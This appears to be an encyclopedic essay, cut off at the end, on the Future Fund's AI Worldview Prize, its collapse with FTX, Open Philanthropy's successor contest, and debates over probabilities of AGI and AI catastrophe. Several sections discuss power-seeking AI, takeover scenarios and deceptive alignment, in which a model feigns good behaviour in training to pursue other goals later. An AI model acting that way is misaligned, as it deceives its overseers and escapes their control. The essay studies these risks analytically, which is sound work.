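# The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize: objections to its probabilities and its design

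## What the prize and its successor asked, and what became of them

The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize was a competition for essays about the future of artificial intelligence. The Future Fund was a philanthropy funded by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and it made grants to projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. On 23 September 2022 it published its probability estimates on three questions about AI that mattered to its grantmaking, and offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed those estimates by enough. FTX went bankrupt seven weeks later, before the fund had awarded any prizes. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), an older foundation with similar interests, ran a smaller contest on two of the three questions and paid six winners.

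### The terms of the prize

Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, signed the announcement with Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Avital Balwit. It appeared on the EA Forum, the online discussion site of effective altruism, a movement for using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. MacAskill, a philosopher, was a founder of the movement.

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said they wanted outsiders to attack the fund's assumptions about AI, which they thought nobody had examined hard enough. They strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: the focus on AI was "a misguided sideshow", the fund was doing too little about AI, or it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. They expected the answer to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. FTX had said in March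 that it would give $1 billion through the fund at $100 million a year, according to Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. At that rate, the top prize would have been less than a week's giving.

The other reason was to test prizes as a way of giving money away. If the competition turned up knowledge that changed the fund's priorities, the team would count that heavily in favour of the method, and a failure might count against it. The team also had in mind the complaint people sometimes make that speculation about AI is foolish and that experts could easily explain why but don't bother, and a prize this large gave those experts a reason to do so.

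All three probabilities concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the prize defined in its own way. Beckstead and colleagues asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Different programs could do different jobs, and whole companies could run without people, managers included. Under the prize's definition, AGI has arrived once AI systems transform the world as profoundly as such programs would. Because the test is the size of the change, machines could fail at a few jobs, such as giving emotional support, and still qualify. On a literal reading, programs that matched people at everything would not qualify if the economy carried on as before. Human extinction, or a drastic limit on humanity's future, counts automatically, because neither need show up as economic growth.

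For each of three propositions, the fund gave its current probability (the baseline) and the thresholds an entry had to reach to win one of the large prizes.

| Proposition | Baseline | Thresholds for $500,000 | Thresholds for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
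| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% (no upper threshold) | None |

### What the three numbers meant

The 15% is a conditional probability: the chance of one thing on the supposition that another has happened. Take only the futures in which AGI arrives by 2070, weight them by how likely they are, and ask what share of them end in misalignment catastrophe, which here means extinction or a drastic and lasting loss of potential because people lose control of AGI. In symbols,

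P(catastrophe | AGI by 2070) = P(catastrophe and AGI by 2070) ÷ P(AGI by 2070).

An argument that AGI is a long way off therefore does not change the 15%, unless it also bears on how things would go once AGI came. The overall risk is the 15% multiplied by the probability of AGI by 2070. The fund published no figure for that probability, but it must lie between the 20% for 2043 and the 60% for 2100. The baselines therefore put the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and ends in such a catastrophe at between 3% and 9%. The deadline applies only to AGI. The catastrophe could come later, but it has to come through loss of control. Beckstead and colleagues named a second danger, that a few people with the best AI might seize lasting power, but they gave no probability for it and offered no prize on it.

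Each baseline is a credence, a person's subjective probability, which the team explained as the betting odds that person would consider fair. Someone whose credence in AGI by 2043 is 20% thinks $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then, and would as soon sell the ticket as buy it. That is a much weaker claim than a scientific measurement. The team raised the question themselves, asking whether the numbers rested on detailed published models with strong empirical support, and answered no. In a footnote they added that the numbers were Beckstead's own, given "for the sake of definiteness", and did not necessarily represent the rest of the team or its funders. (His reasons for them come up in the next two sections.)

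The distance from baseline to threshold is easier to judge in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Evidence multiplies the odds, so an observation that is three times as likely if a proposition is true as if it is false triples them. A credence of 15% is odds of about 0.18, and 35% is odds of about 0.54, so reaching the upper $500,000 threshold for catastrophe took evidence that tripled Beckstead's odds. Reaching the lower one, 7%, took evidence that cut them by a factor of 2.3. All five $500,000 thresholds were a factor of between 2.25 and 3.5 from the baseline odds. The $1.5 million prizes required much larger changes, dividing the odds by almost six to get from 15% to 3% or multiplying them by seventeen to get to 75%.

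### Who could win what

The fund promised at most one award in each of the largest categories, and kept the right to pay intermediate sums for intermediate shifts in its probabilities. It also offered two smaller prizes that did not depend on reaching a threshold. One was $200,000 for a significant original analysis that the fund came to regard as the new canonical reference on any of the three questions, so people who agreed with the baselines could also win. The team gave Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power as examples of earlier work that would have qualified. The other prize was $200,000 for a canonical critique of the fund's position.

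The fund also guaranteed $50,000 for each of the three analyses that most informed its overall view, and $15,000 for each of the next three to ten. The minimum was six awards worth $195,000, though the fund might give fewer of these smaller awards if someone won a large one.

Entries had to be new work published between the announcement and 23 December 2022. The fund judged them itself, and its decisions were final. It did not promise to read every entry and planned to rely on people it trusted to identify those that deserved serious attention.

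To check its own fairness, the fund arranged for a second set of judges. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, was to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The panel would independently review a selection of the entries with the most votes or nominations, looking for anyone who had won no prize but would have won if the panel had been judging. If the missed prize was a large one, the fund would pay that entrant $200,000 or more, with a limit of one such payment for each of the three questions. For the smaller prizes, it would add awards on the panel's recommendation.

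So the panel could add winners but not remove any. It also could not grant the full sum. If an essay moved the superforecasters' probability below 3% but left Beckstead's at 15%, it was guaranteed $200,000, and the fund would decide whether to award more. The team conceded that superforecasters had shown their skill only on events in the nearer future, and described them as "a lay jury". It included the panel because entrants might well doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that the spending had been a mistake.

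### The collapse

The competition ran for just over half its planned length. In early November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, FTX's sister company, held too much of its wealth in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw $6 billion in three days, according to *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO* (Morris, 2022), and the exchange could not meet the demand.

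On Thursday 10 November, the five people who had announced the prize resigned. In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had been paying for them. They expected the fund to break many of its commitments to grantees. The next morning, FTX and more than 130 affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, stepped down as chief executive.

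Beckstead then put a notice at the top of the prize announcement, writing in a personal capacity because he no longer worked for the fund. He wrote that payment of the prizes now seemed very unlikely and that he was sorry for the disruption to contestants. The people the entrants had hoped to persuade were also no longer there to judge the entries.

*Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), the EA Forum's index of posts with the prize's tag, lists sixteen from the weeks between the announcement and the resignations, and authors could also publish on other sites. Some of the sixteen posts argue that AGI is close and others that it is nowhere near. Other people were still writing when the resignations came. On 11 November David Johnston posted notes for an unfinished essay, *How likely are malign priors over objectives?* (2022), with "aborted WIP" in the title. He explained in the first line that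 he presumed the competition was off and could not justify more time on the essay.

In *Question just to double-check*, a comment thread under the resignation letter, participants discussed whether entrants were owed anything. One suggested that another funder should step in, perhaps with smaller prizes, and had already asked Open Philanthropy. Another replied that the prize had no better claim than the fund's other broken promises, and that any settlement should treat them all openly and fairly. A third argued that withdrawing a grant for work that has not started is unfair, but that refusing to pay for finished work is worse and does more to discourage people from taking part next time. The same commenter admitted that it was unclear how this applied to a prize. It is unclear because a grantee had been promised a definite sum, while an entrant had lost a chance at a large sum and a better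 chance at a share of the guaranteed $195,000, and nobody could now say which entrants would have won.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

On 21 November, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) promised a competition in the same spirit early the next year, because Open Philanthropy did not want the effort people had already put in to go to waste. Schukraft called it a new contest, not a continuation. It would have a smaller prize pool, different judges and a different method of choosing winners. Beckstead added a line to his notice on the original announcement, encouraging entrants to save their work and submit it to the new contest.

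For about two weeks this gave anyone with a finished essay a reason to delay publishing it, in case only later work would count. On 8 December Schukraft confirmed in the comments that anything published after 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize, would be eligible.

The contest opened in March 2023 and closed on 31 May. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, described it as the "spiritual successor" to the prize. It kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe given AGI by 2070, and dropped the one about 2100. It also changed the definition of AGI slightly, to AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. This defined AGI by its abilities, whereas the Future Fund had defined it by its effects, so a very capable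 system not yet in wide use could count as AGI for the contest but not for the prize. The difference probably mattered little to entrants, because Open Philanthropy also welcomed essays that used related concepts.

The bigger change was that the new prizes had no thresholds. Six essays would share $225,000 regardless of how far they moved anyone's views: two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000. The total was a small fraction of what the Future Fund might have paid, but slightly more than the $195,000 it had guaranteed, so an entrant who had never expected to reach a threshold lost little when the sponsor changed.

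The judges were Open Philanthropy employees and contractors. Open Philanthropy (2023) kept their names secret so that entrants would not write for one particular judge's beliefs. It instead published the range of the judges' credences, which ran from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The Future Fund had offered $500,000 to anyone who moved its own credence in AGI by 2043 from 20% to either 10% or 45%, which were roughly the lowest and highest credences on the panel. On catastrophe, the panel's range extended beyond both of the fund's thresholds, 7% and 35%.

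Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), judges scored each essay from 0 to 10 on two criteria. The first, weighted 67%, was how far the essay uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about the probability of AGI by 2043 or about the threat from AGI. The second, weighted 33%, was how far it clarified the concepts behind those beliefs. An essay that changed no beliefs could thus score at most 3.3 out of 10. A judge could keep the same best guess but become more or less sure of it, and Open Philanthropy counted this change of belief as a way of informing its thinking. It also gave credit for identifying a crux, a belief that, if changed, would change someone's conclusion.

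The contest drew 135 submissions. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), published at the end of September, named the six winners and a seventh award made outside the competition.

| Award | Amount | Recipient | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prize | $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | *AGI and the EMH* |
| First prize | $50,000 | Quintin Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* |
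| Second prize | $37,500 | David Wheaton | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* |
| Second prize | $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* |
| Third prize | $25,000 | Michael Cohen | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* |
| Third prize | $25,000 | Alex Bates | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* |
| Separate award | $75,000 | Forecasting Research Institute | *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* |

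At least one of these came from the original competition. Bates had published *'Dissolving' AI Risk* on the EA Forum on 18 October 2022 under the Future Fund prize's tag, and received $25,000 for it from a different funder almost a year later.

Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, that they had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. The list of winners is therefore not a record of what Open Philanthropy came to believe. Schukraft gave no figure for how much any essay had changed anyone's credence.

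The separate award went to a research group for its report on a tournament held between June and October 2022. In the tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risks of human catastrophe and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", higher praise than he gave any of the six essays. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the group's later research.

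## Was 15% the right probability of catastrophe?

Beckstead named a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy as the main source for his 15%. He thought Carlsmith's probabilities were "pretty reasonable", though the final estimate was perhaps somewhat low, and said he would probably change his mind about the 15% if someone convinced him that those probabilities were far off.

### Carlsmith's calculation

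Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or political strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. The table calls these systems "advanced agents".

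| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
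| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5% accounts for the chance that nobody manages to build such systems by 2070. The prize told entrants to assume that AGI had arrived, so the comparable figure is 5.1% divided by the 65% chance of such systems by 2070, or about 8%. This is just above the 7% threshold at which the fund would have paid $500,000.

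In May 2022, four months before the prize, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greg Colbourn pointed out in a comment on the announcement that dividing the new estimate by 0.65 gives a little over 15%. This assumes that Carlsmith still put the probability that advanced agents were coming at 65%, but he published no new numbers for the premises. If he had raised it to 80%, the same 10% would imply only 12.5%.

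Carlsmith's estimate also covered only catastrophes by 2070, while the prize set a deadline only for AGI. He wrote that a later date would raise his numbers. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that bypass one of his premises, for example if someone built these agents out of curiosity. Both adjustments favour Beckstead's view that 5% was somewhat low.

It is hard to put much weight on any of these figures, and Carlsmith didn't. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises, the results ranged from 1% to 40%. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by eleven, and an entrant could have won $500,000 for changing Beckstead's odds by a good deal less.

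Carlsmith also worried that adding premises tends to push the product down, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. He tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, but admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

### What counted as a catastrophe

In the comments under the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, readers tried the prize's definition of catastrophe on some awkward cases.

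One reader described a future that is wonderful by today's standards but has 1% or less of the value humanity could have achieved. Beckstead replied that it counts toward the 15%, which therefore includes some futures in which nobody dies. The same reader asked about an AGI that faithfully serves someone with bad values, such as giving no weight to animal suffering, and makes those values permanent. Beckstead said that this does not count, although it "would be a really big deal".

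Another asked about a person who uses AI to design a virus that wipes out humanity. Beckstead would not count that AI as AGI. He probably would count an AI that formed the intention itself and made and released the virus without human direction, even if it could not yet automate the economy.

He did not reply to a harder case, in which a nuclear war is fairly likely before 2070 even without AGI. By then AGI might be gathering intelligence for generals or running some of the weapons, which would make it part of the chain of events that led to the war. The commenter warned that, unless the fund ruled such arguments out, they would go into the entry to collect "all the allowed percentage points". The definition requires "loss of control", which probably excludes a war that people would have started without AGI. But a funder mostly wants to know how much AGI adds to the danger, and the commenter's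 suggestion to compare the risk of extinction with and without AGI would have measured that directly.

Defining the 15% as fair betting odds raises a different problem, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. A commenter suggested imagining a gambler who watches from outside the world, and Beckstead agreed this was roughly what he meant.

Publishing a forecast can also change the risk it estimates. Colbourn, repeating a point by Michael Dickens, observed that a high published probability attracts money and effort that reduce the risk, while a low one does the reverse. He thought it much easier to argue for more than 35% "as things stand". Beckstead did not answer him, but he told someone else that his probabilities for AGI's arrival were unconditional, meaning that they allowed for any slowdown people might bring about. If the 15% works the same way, it already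 allows for everything people will do about the risk, including whatever the fund would have paid for. This is a normal way to forecast, but a funder cannot learn from it how much its own money would change the risk.

### The case that 15% was too low

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI, put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He explained why in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), a forum post published two months before the prize opened. Soares listed things that must all go right to prevent a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith had listed things that must all go wrong for one to happen. Soares argued that a leading developer needs a workable plan for using AGI to protect the world, and enough of a lead over its rivals to carry it out. Researchers need to notice every lethal technical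 problem early enough to solve it. Managers under great pressure need to tell real solutions from fake ones, and the technology must not leak.

The choice between these two structures greatly affects the estimated risk. If six steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 26%. The risk of catastrophe is then 26% if catastrophe requires all six steps, but 74% if survival does.

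Soares conceded that his steps were correlated, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, because a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. But he thought the common factor was human competence, and he considered it scarce, citing the American government's response to COVID-19. He said his argument would fail if humanity quickly became far more competent about AGI than it seemed to be about everything else.

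A commenter pointed out that the list assumes an early AI with bad goals would win a fight against humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended this assumption by citing AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing itself. He granted that this was only a strong hint about other fields. It seems a weaker hint than he thought, since a Go program can play millions of games without a laboratory or anyone's cooperation. Carlsmith gave the corresponding premise a 40% probability, partly because he expected smaller disasters to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans.

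On Carlsmith's numbers, Soares could not reach the 35% threshold by raising that 40% alone. Raising it to near certainty increases the risk given AGI from 8% to only 20%. The risk reaches 49% only if the other 40%, for the difficulty of building safe agents, also becomes a near certainty. To win the upper prize, an entrant had to persuade Beckstead both that safe agents are very hard to build and that people would fail to contain the unsafe ones.

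Some people at Open Philanthropy were already close to that position. In a small survey that Bensinger ran before the prize, four of its staff gave 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%, an average of 35%, as the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The question did not assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, so their answers to the prize's question might have been higher. But these are four people at an organisation that funds work on AI risk, and Carlsmith, who also worked there, warned that he and the people he discussed the subject with were heavily selected for being worried about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists an even wider range of estimates from prominent researchers, from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

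### Bates's 1.6%

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, was the most ambitious attempt to lower the 15% estimate. It made hardly any new claims about AI, arguing instead that people had been averaging their uncertainty wrongly.

He adapted Carlsmith's premises to the prize's question, dropping the one about whether anyone builds the AI and adding one to exclude deliberate misuse. Then he surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%. When he asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. Both figures are higher than Beckstead's 15%.

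Bates next generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. To make each one, he picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions, took that person's answer, and multiplied the six answers. He borrowed the technique from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more.

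The products cluster at the low end because one low answer sharply reduces the product, and no high answer can raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

To get a single figure, Bates took the geometric mean of the 5,000 odds (the 5,000th root of their product) and converted it back into a probability. This gave his headline figure of 1.6%, which would have been worth $1.5 million if Beckstead had adopted it. The simple mean of the same forecasts was 9.6%, which would not have reached any prize threshold.

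The simple mean is the right average for a decision about money. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $20 and pays $100, and you think its chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. If you buy many such tickets, about 25% will win, so the ticket is a good buy. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, and somebody relying on it would turn the ticket down. The Future Fund asked for fair betting odds, which are the odds at which the buyer of many tickets breaks even.

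The geometric mean does have a good record for a different task, combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and Bates was arguably doing that. But then he should have kept each person's forecast whole, and he instead split the forecasts into stages and mixed estimates from different people. Mixing them treats a person's answer about one stage as independent of their answer about the next.

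Suppose there are two stages and two forecasters. One gives 90% at both stages and the other gives 10% at both. Their overall forecasts are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Shuffling their answers gives four equally likely combinations, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of 25%. The two 9% combinations mix an optimist's answer with a pessimist's, so they represent a view that neither forecaster holds.

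Bates called his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When a reader suggested a test in the discussion of the essay, he multiplied each respondent's own six answers together and averaged the results:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shuffled between respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

He did not think the difference was large enough to invalidate the approach, which is reasonable if you accept the geometric mean, because 2.3% is still below 3%. But with the simple mean and the answers kept together, his respondents' estimate is slightly above Beckstead's 15%.

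Bates's advice to funders is more convincing than his headline claim. If the risk is probably tiny but might be enormous, it is worth paying a lot to find out which, and Bates thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. However, his data show how opinions vary among 42 people, and reading that spread as the chance that the world is safe or dangerous requires a further assumption.

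### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which won the separate $75,000 award, put the question to people with a record of forecasting well. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks took part in 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They also paid for persuasive written explanations.

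| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction by 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, supposing AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The last two rows come from a survey after the tournament and are the closest to the prize's question, since the organisers defined AGI in almost the same words as the prize. Both groups gave probabilities well below 15%, but they were forecasting only extinction. Beckstead also counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and he did not say how much of his 15% was extinction. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 3% can also accept 15% only if they believe that most misalignment catastrophes would leave people alive.

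The discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups' views. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. Some participants later blamed the format. One, whose teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came.

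The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect which experts were willing to spend months debating extinction risk.

Three years later, the institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) on the 38 shorter-range questions whose answers were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that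 year.

The superforecasters' misses don't show that they were also wrong about the danger, because the misses were about how fast AI would improve, and the 15% assumes that AGI has already arrived. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their views on existential risk. The misses weaken the superforecasters' 0.38%, which depended partly on AGI being far off, but they bear much less on the 1% and 3%.

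### Arguments about how AI would behave

Four other winners of Open Philanthropy's contest argued for lower risk from history or from the way AI systems learn.

On the day the prize opened, Zach Freitas-Groff wrote in a comment that he wanted to collect reference classes for extinction and takeover by AGI, meaning sets of comparable past events whose frequency could serve as a first guess at the probability. He acknowledged that choosing the set is difficult. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, but the species that share the planet with humans have often fared badly. Even that second comparison is loose because, as Carlsmith remarked, chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice yet have never controlled the fate of mice.

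Humans became far more capable in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and some people, including Soares, expect AI to make a similar leap and stop behaving well when it does. Quintin Pope rejected this analogy. He argued that humans leapt ahead because they began to pass on their knowledge through culture, whereas most of what an animal learned had previously died with it. AI training has no comparable store of lost learning to recover, so in his view the human case is no evidence that AI will leap. If Pope is right, one argument for sudden progress fails, but others remain. Carlsmith's example of very rapid progress was AI systems taking over the work of improving AI, a possibility that does not depend on the analogy with evolution.

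Michael Cohen claimed that an AI that only predicts what a person would do, and then does it, should be about as likely to overthrow humanity as the people it copies. This is persuasive for a pure imitator, but developers also train their models by rewarding successful results, which can teach a model to do things no human would have done. And Carlsmith expected strong incentives to build advanced agents because planning is useful for many of the tasks people want done.

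David Wheaton considered deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goals behaves well during training so that it can pursue those goals later. He put its probability below 1% by default because he expected training to give a model the intended goal before it had both long-term aims of its own and enough understanding of its situation to deceive anyone. The natural reply is that today's models are trained on a vast amount of text about AI, including how developers train it, before anyone starts to shape their goals. They may well understand their situation first, and Wheaton's estimate would then depend heavily on training giving them the right goals before they form long-term aims of their own.

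## Was 20% the right probability of AGI by 2043?

### Where the number came from

The 15% was conditional on AGI having arrived. Beckstead forecast when it would arrive by blending several rough models. In the announcement, Beckstead and colleagues describe the forecast as a "roughly trapezoidal" probability density, a curve whose area between two dates gives the probability that AGI arrives between them. The curve was about twice as high at the start as in 2100, with a long tail after that.

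This shape and the 60% for 2100 are enough to reconstruct the 20%. Suppose the density falls in a straight line over the 77 years from the announcement to 1 January 2100, and let x be the fraction of that time that has passed. Then

P(AGI so far) = 0.4 × (2x − x²/2),

which comes to 60% when x is 1. On 1 January 2043 x is 0.26, and the formula gives 19.6%.

The same curve implies figures that Beckstead did not publish. It puts the probability of AGI by 2070 at 41%, and multiplying that by his 15% gives an overall risk of about 6%. The probability of AGI does not reach 50% until around 2083.

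The shape of Beckstead's probability curve follows from his view that people knew little about how much computation AGI would need. He spread his uncertainty evenly over powers of ten, from the amount a brain uses to somewhat less than evolution used. If developers' computing power grows by a constant factor each year, they pass each power of ten in the same time, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in every year. Beckstead expected growth to slow, so he gave later years lower probabilities. He said he trusted the curve more than this derivation of it.

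He named two reports as inputs. In one, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated the probability of AGI before considering any details of AI research. His method treats research as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success, and lowers the estimated chance after each failure. In a simple version, someone who would have given AGI a 1 in 100 chance in the field's first year would, after 60 years of failure, give it a 1 in 160 chance for the following year and about an 11% chance over the next twenty years. Davidson's own central estimate was 8% by 2036.

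The other report was by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI by comparison with brains and evolution. Her 2020 report gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050 (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). Beckstead's curve gives 14% by the end of 2036, close to her figure. His median was three decades later mainly because he left a 40% chance that AGI would come after 2100 or never.

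By the time of the prize, Cotra had brought her median forward to about 2040. A smoothed version of her new forecast gives a 45% probability of AGI by 2043, the threshold at which the fund would have paid $500,000. Beckstead noted that her timeline had shortened but kept his own probability at 20%.

### What the reviewers had already said

Open Philanthropy had paid outside experts to review these reports, and a commenter called nostalgebraist quoted the reviews under the prize announcement. The philosophers Hájek and Strasser thought a figure like 7.3%, Davidson's result at the time, was far too precise for such vague inputs, and preferred a wide range. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern was uncomfortable using a single probability measure at all. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the model was least reliable for the early part of the forecast, where its smooth curve differs most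 from a more realistic lump of probability.

Davidson replied that Hájek, Strasser and Halpern were disputing the precision of his estimate. They had not said it was too high or too low, and Halpern had called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen. This is a fair answer to those three, and anyone deciding how to spend money needs some number. But it doesn't answer Hanson, because the figure Beckstead took from the report, the chance of AGI in the next fourteen years, is the kind of early estimate Hanson distrusted.

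Another of Davidson's reports, on whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, drew more direct disagreement. The economist Ben Jones thought such growth very unlikely, and Dietrich Vollrath put the probability at "Like 0% low" because he expected limits on output and demand to prevent it. Davidson accepted that both gave it much lower odds than he did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later one of the five people who signed the prize announcement, also reviewed the report and found little to disagree with.

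However, the growth reviews matter less to the 20% than they seem to, because the prize's definition of AGI set no rate of growth and entrants could make their own assumptions about how large the economic change would be. Someone who agreed with Vollrath about growth could still have expected AGI by 2043.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest, made the most detailed case for a lower number. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a strong forecasting record. They listed ten events that all had to happen and, as Carlsmith had done with his premises, made each probability conditional on the earlier events.

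| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers find algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
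| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had neither overlooked other routes to AGI nor failed to condition each step on the earlier ones.

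Their defence on other routes depends on a strict reading of the contest. They took its definition to require AI at work throughout the economy by 2043, so their estimate required robots and a vast expansion of chip production. But the contest defined AGI by its abilities, and it also accepted essays on AI that automates science and technology. Beckstead had said that such AI would probably count for the prize too. It might transform the world well before there were enough robots to replace plumbers. However, removing the robots and the chip production raises their estimate to only 1.4%, so a different definition alone does not justify the 20%.

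The conditioning matters more, especially for the 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold, so AGI would have to run on about a thousandth of the computation they attributed to a brain. They were 80% sure that the real requirement was within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. A bell curve with that spread on a logarithmic scale gives about a 17% chance that a thousandth or less would be enough, which is close to their 16%. If they had overestimated the brain's computation by a factor of a thousand, the same curve would give 50%.

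By this point in the list, developers already have algorithms for AGI that learn faster than people. Such systems could work on making themselves cheaper, even if physics limits how far they can improve chips. The two authors seem to have allowed little for this in their 16%. They did condition carefully elsewhere, where they expected AGI to speed up the building of factories and power plants and to make war and regulation more likely.

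Still, correcting one mistake would not raise their estimate to Beckstead's 20%. If their probabilities of avoiding derailment stayed the same, the first five steps would need to average 88% each to reach that figure.

### What interest rates implied

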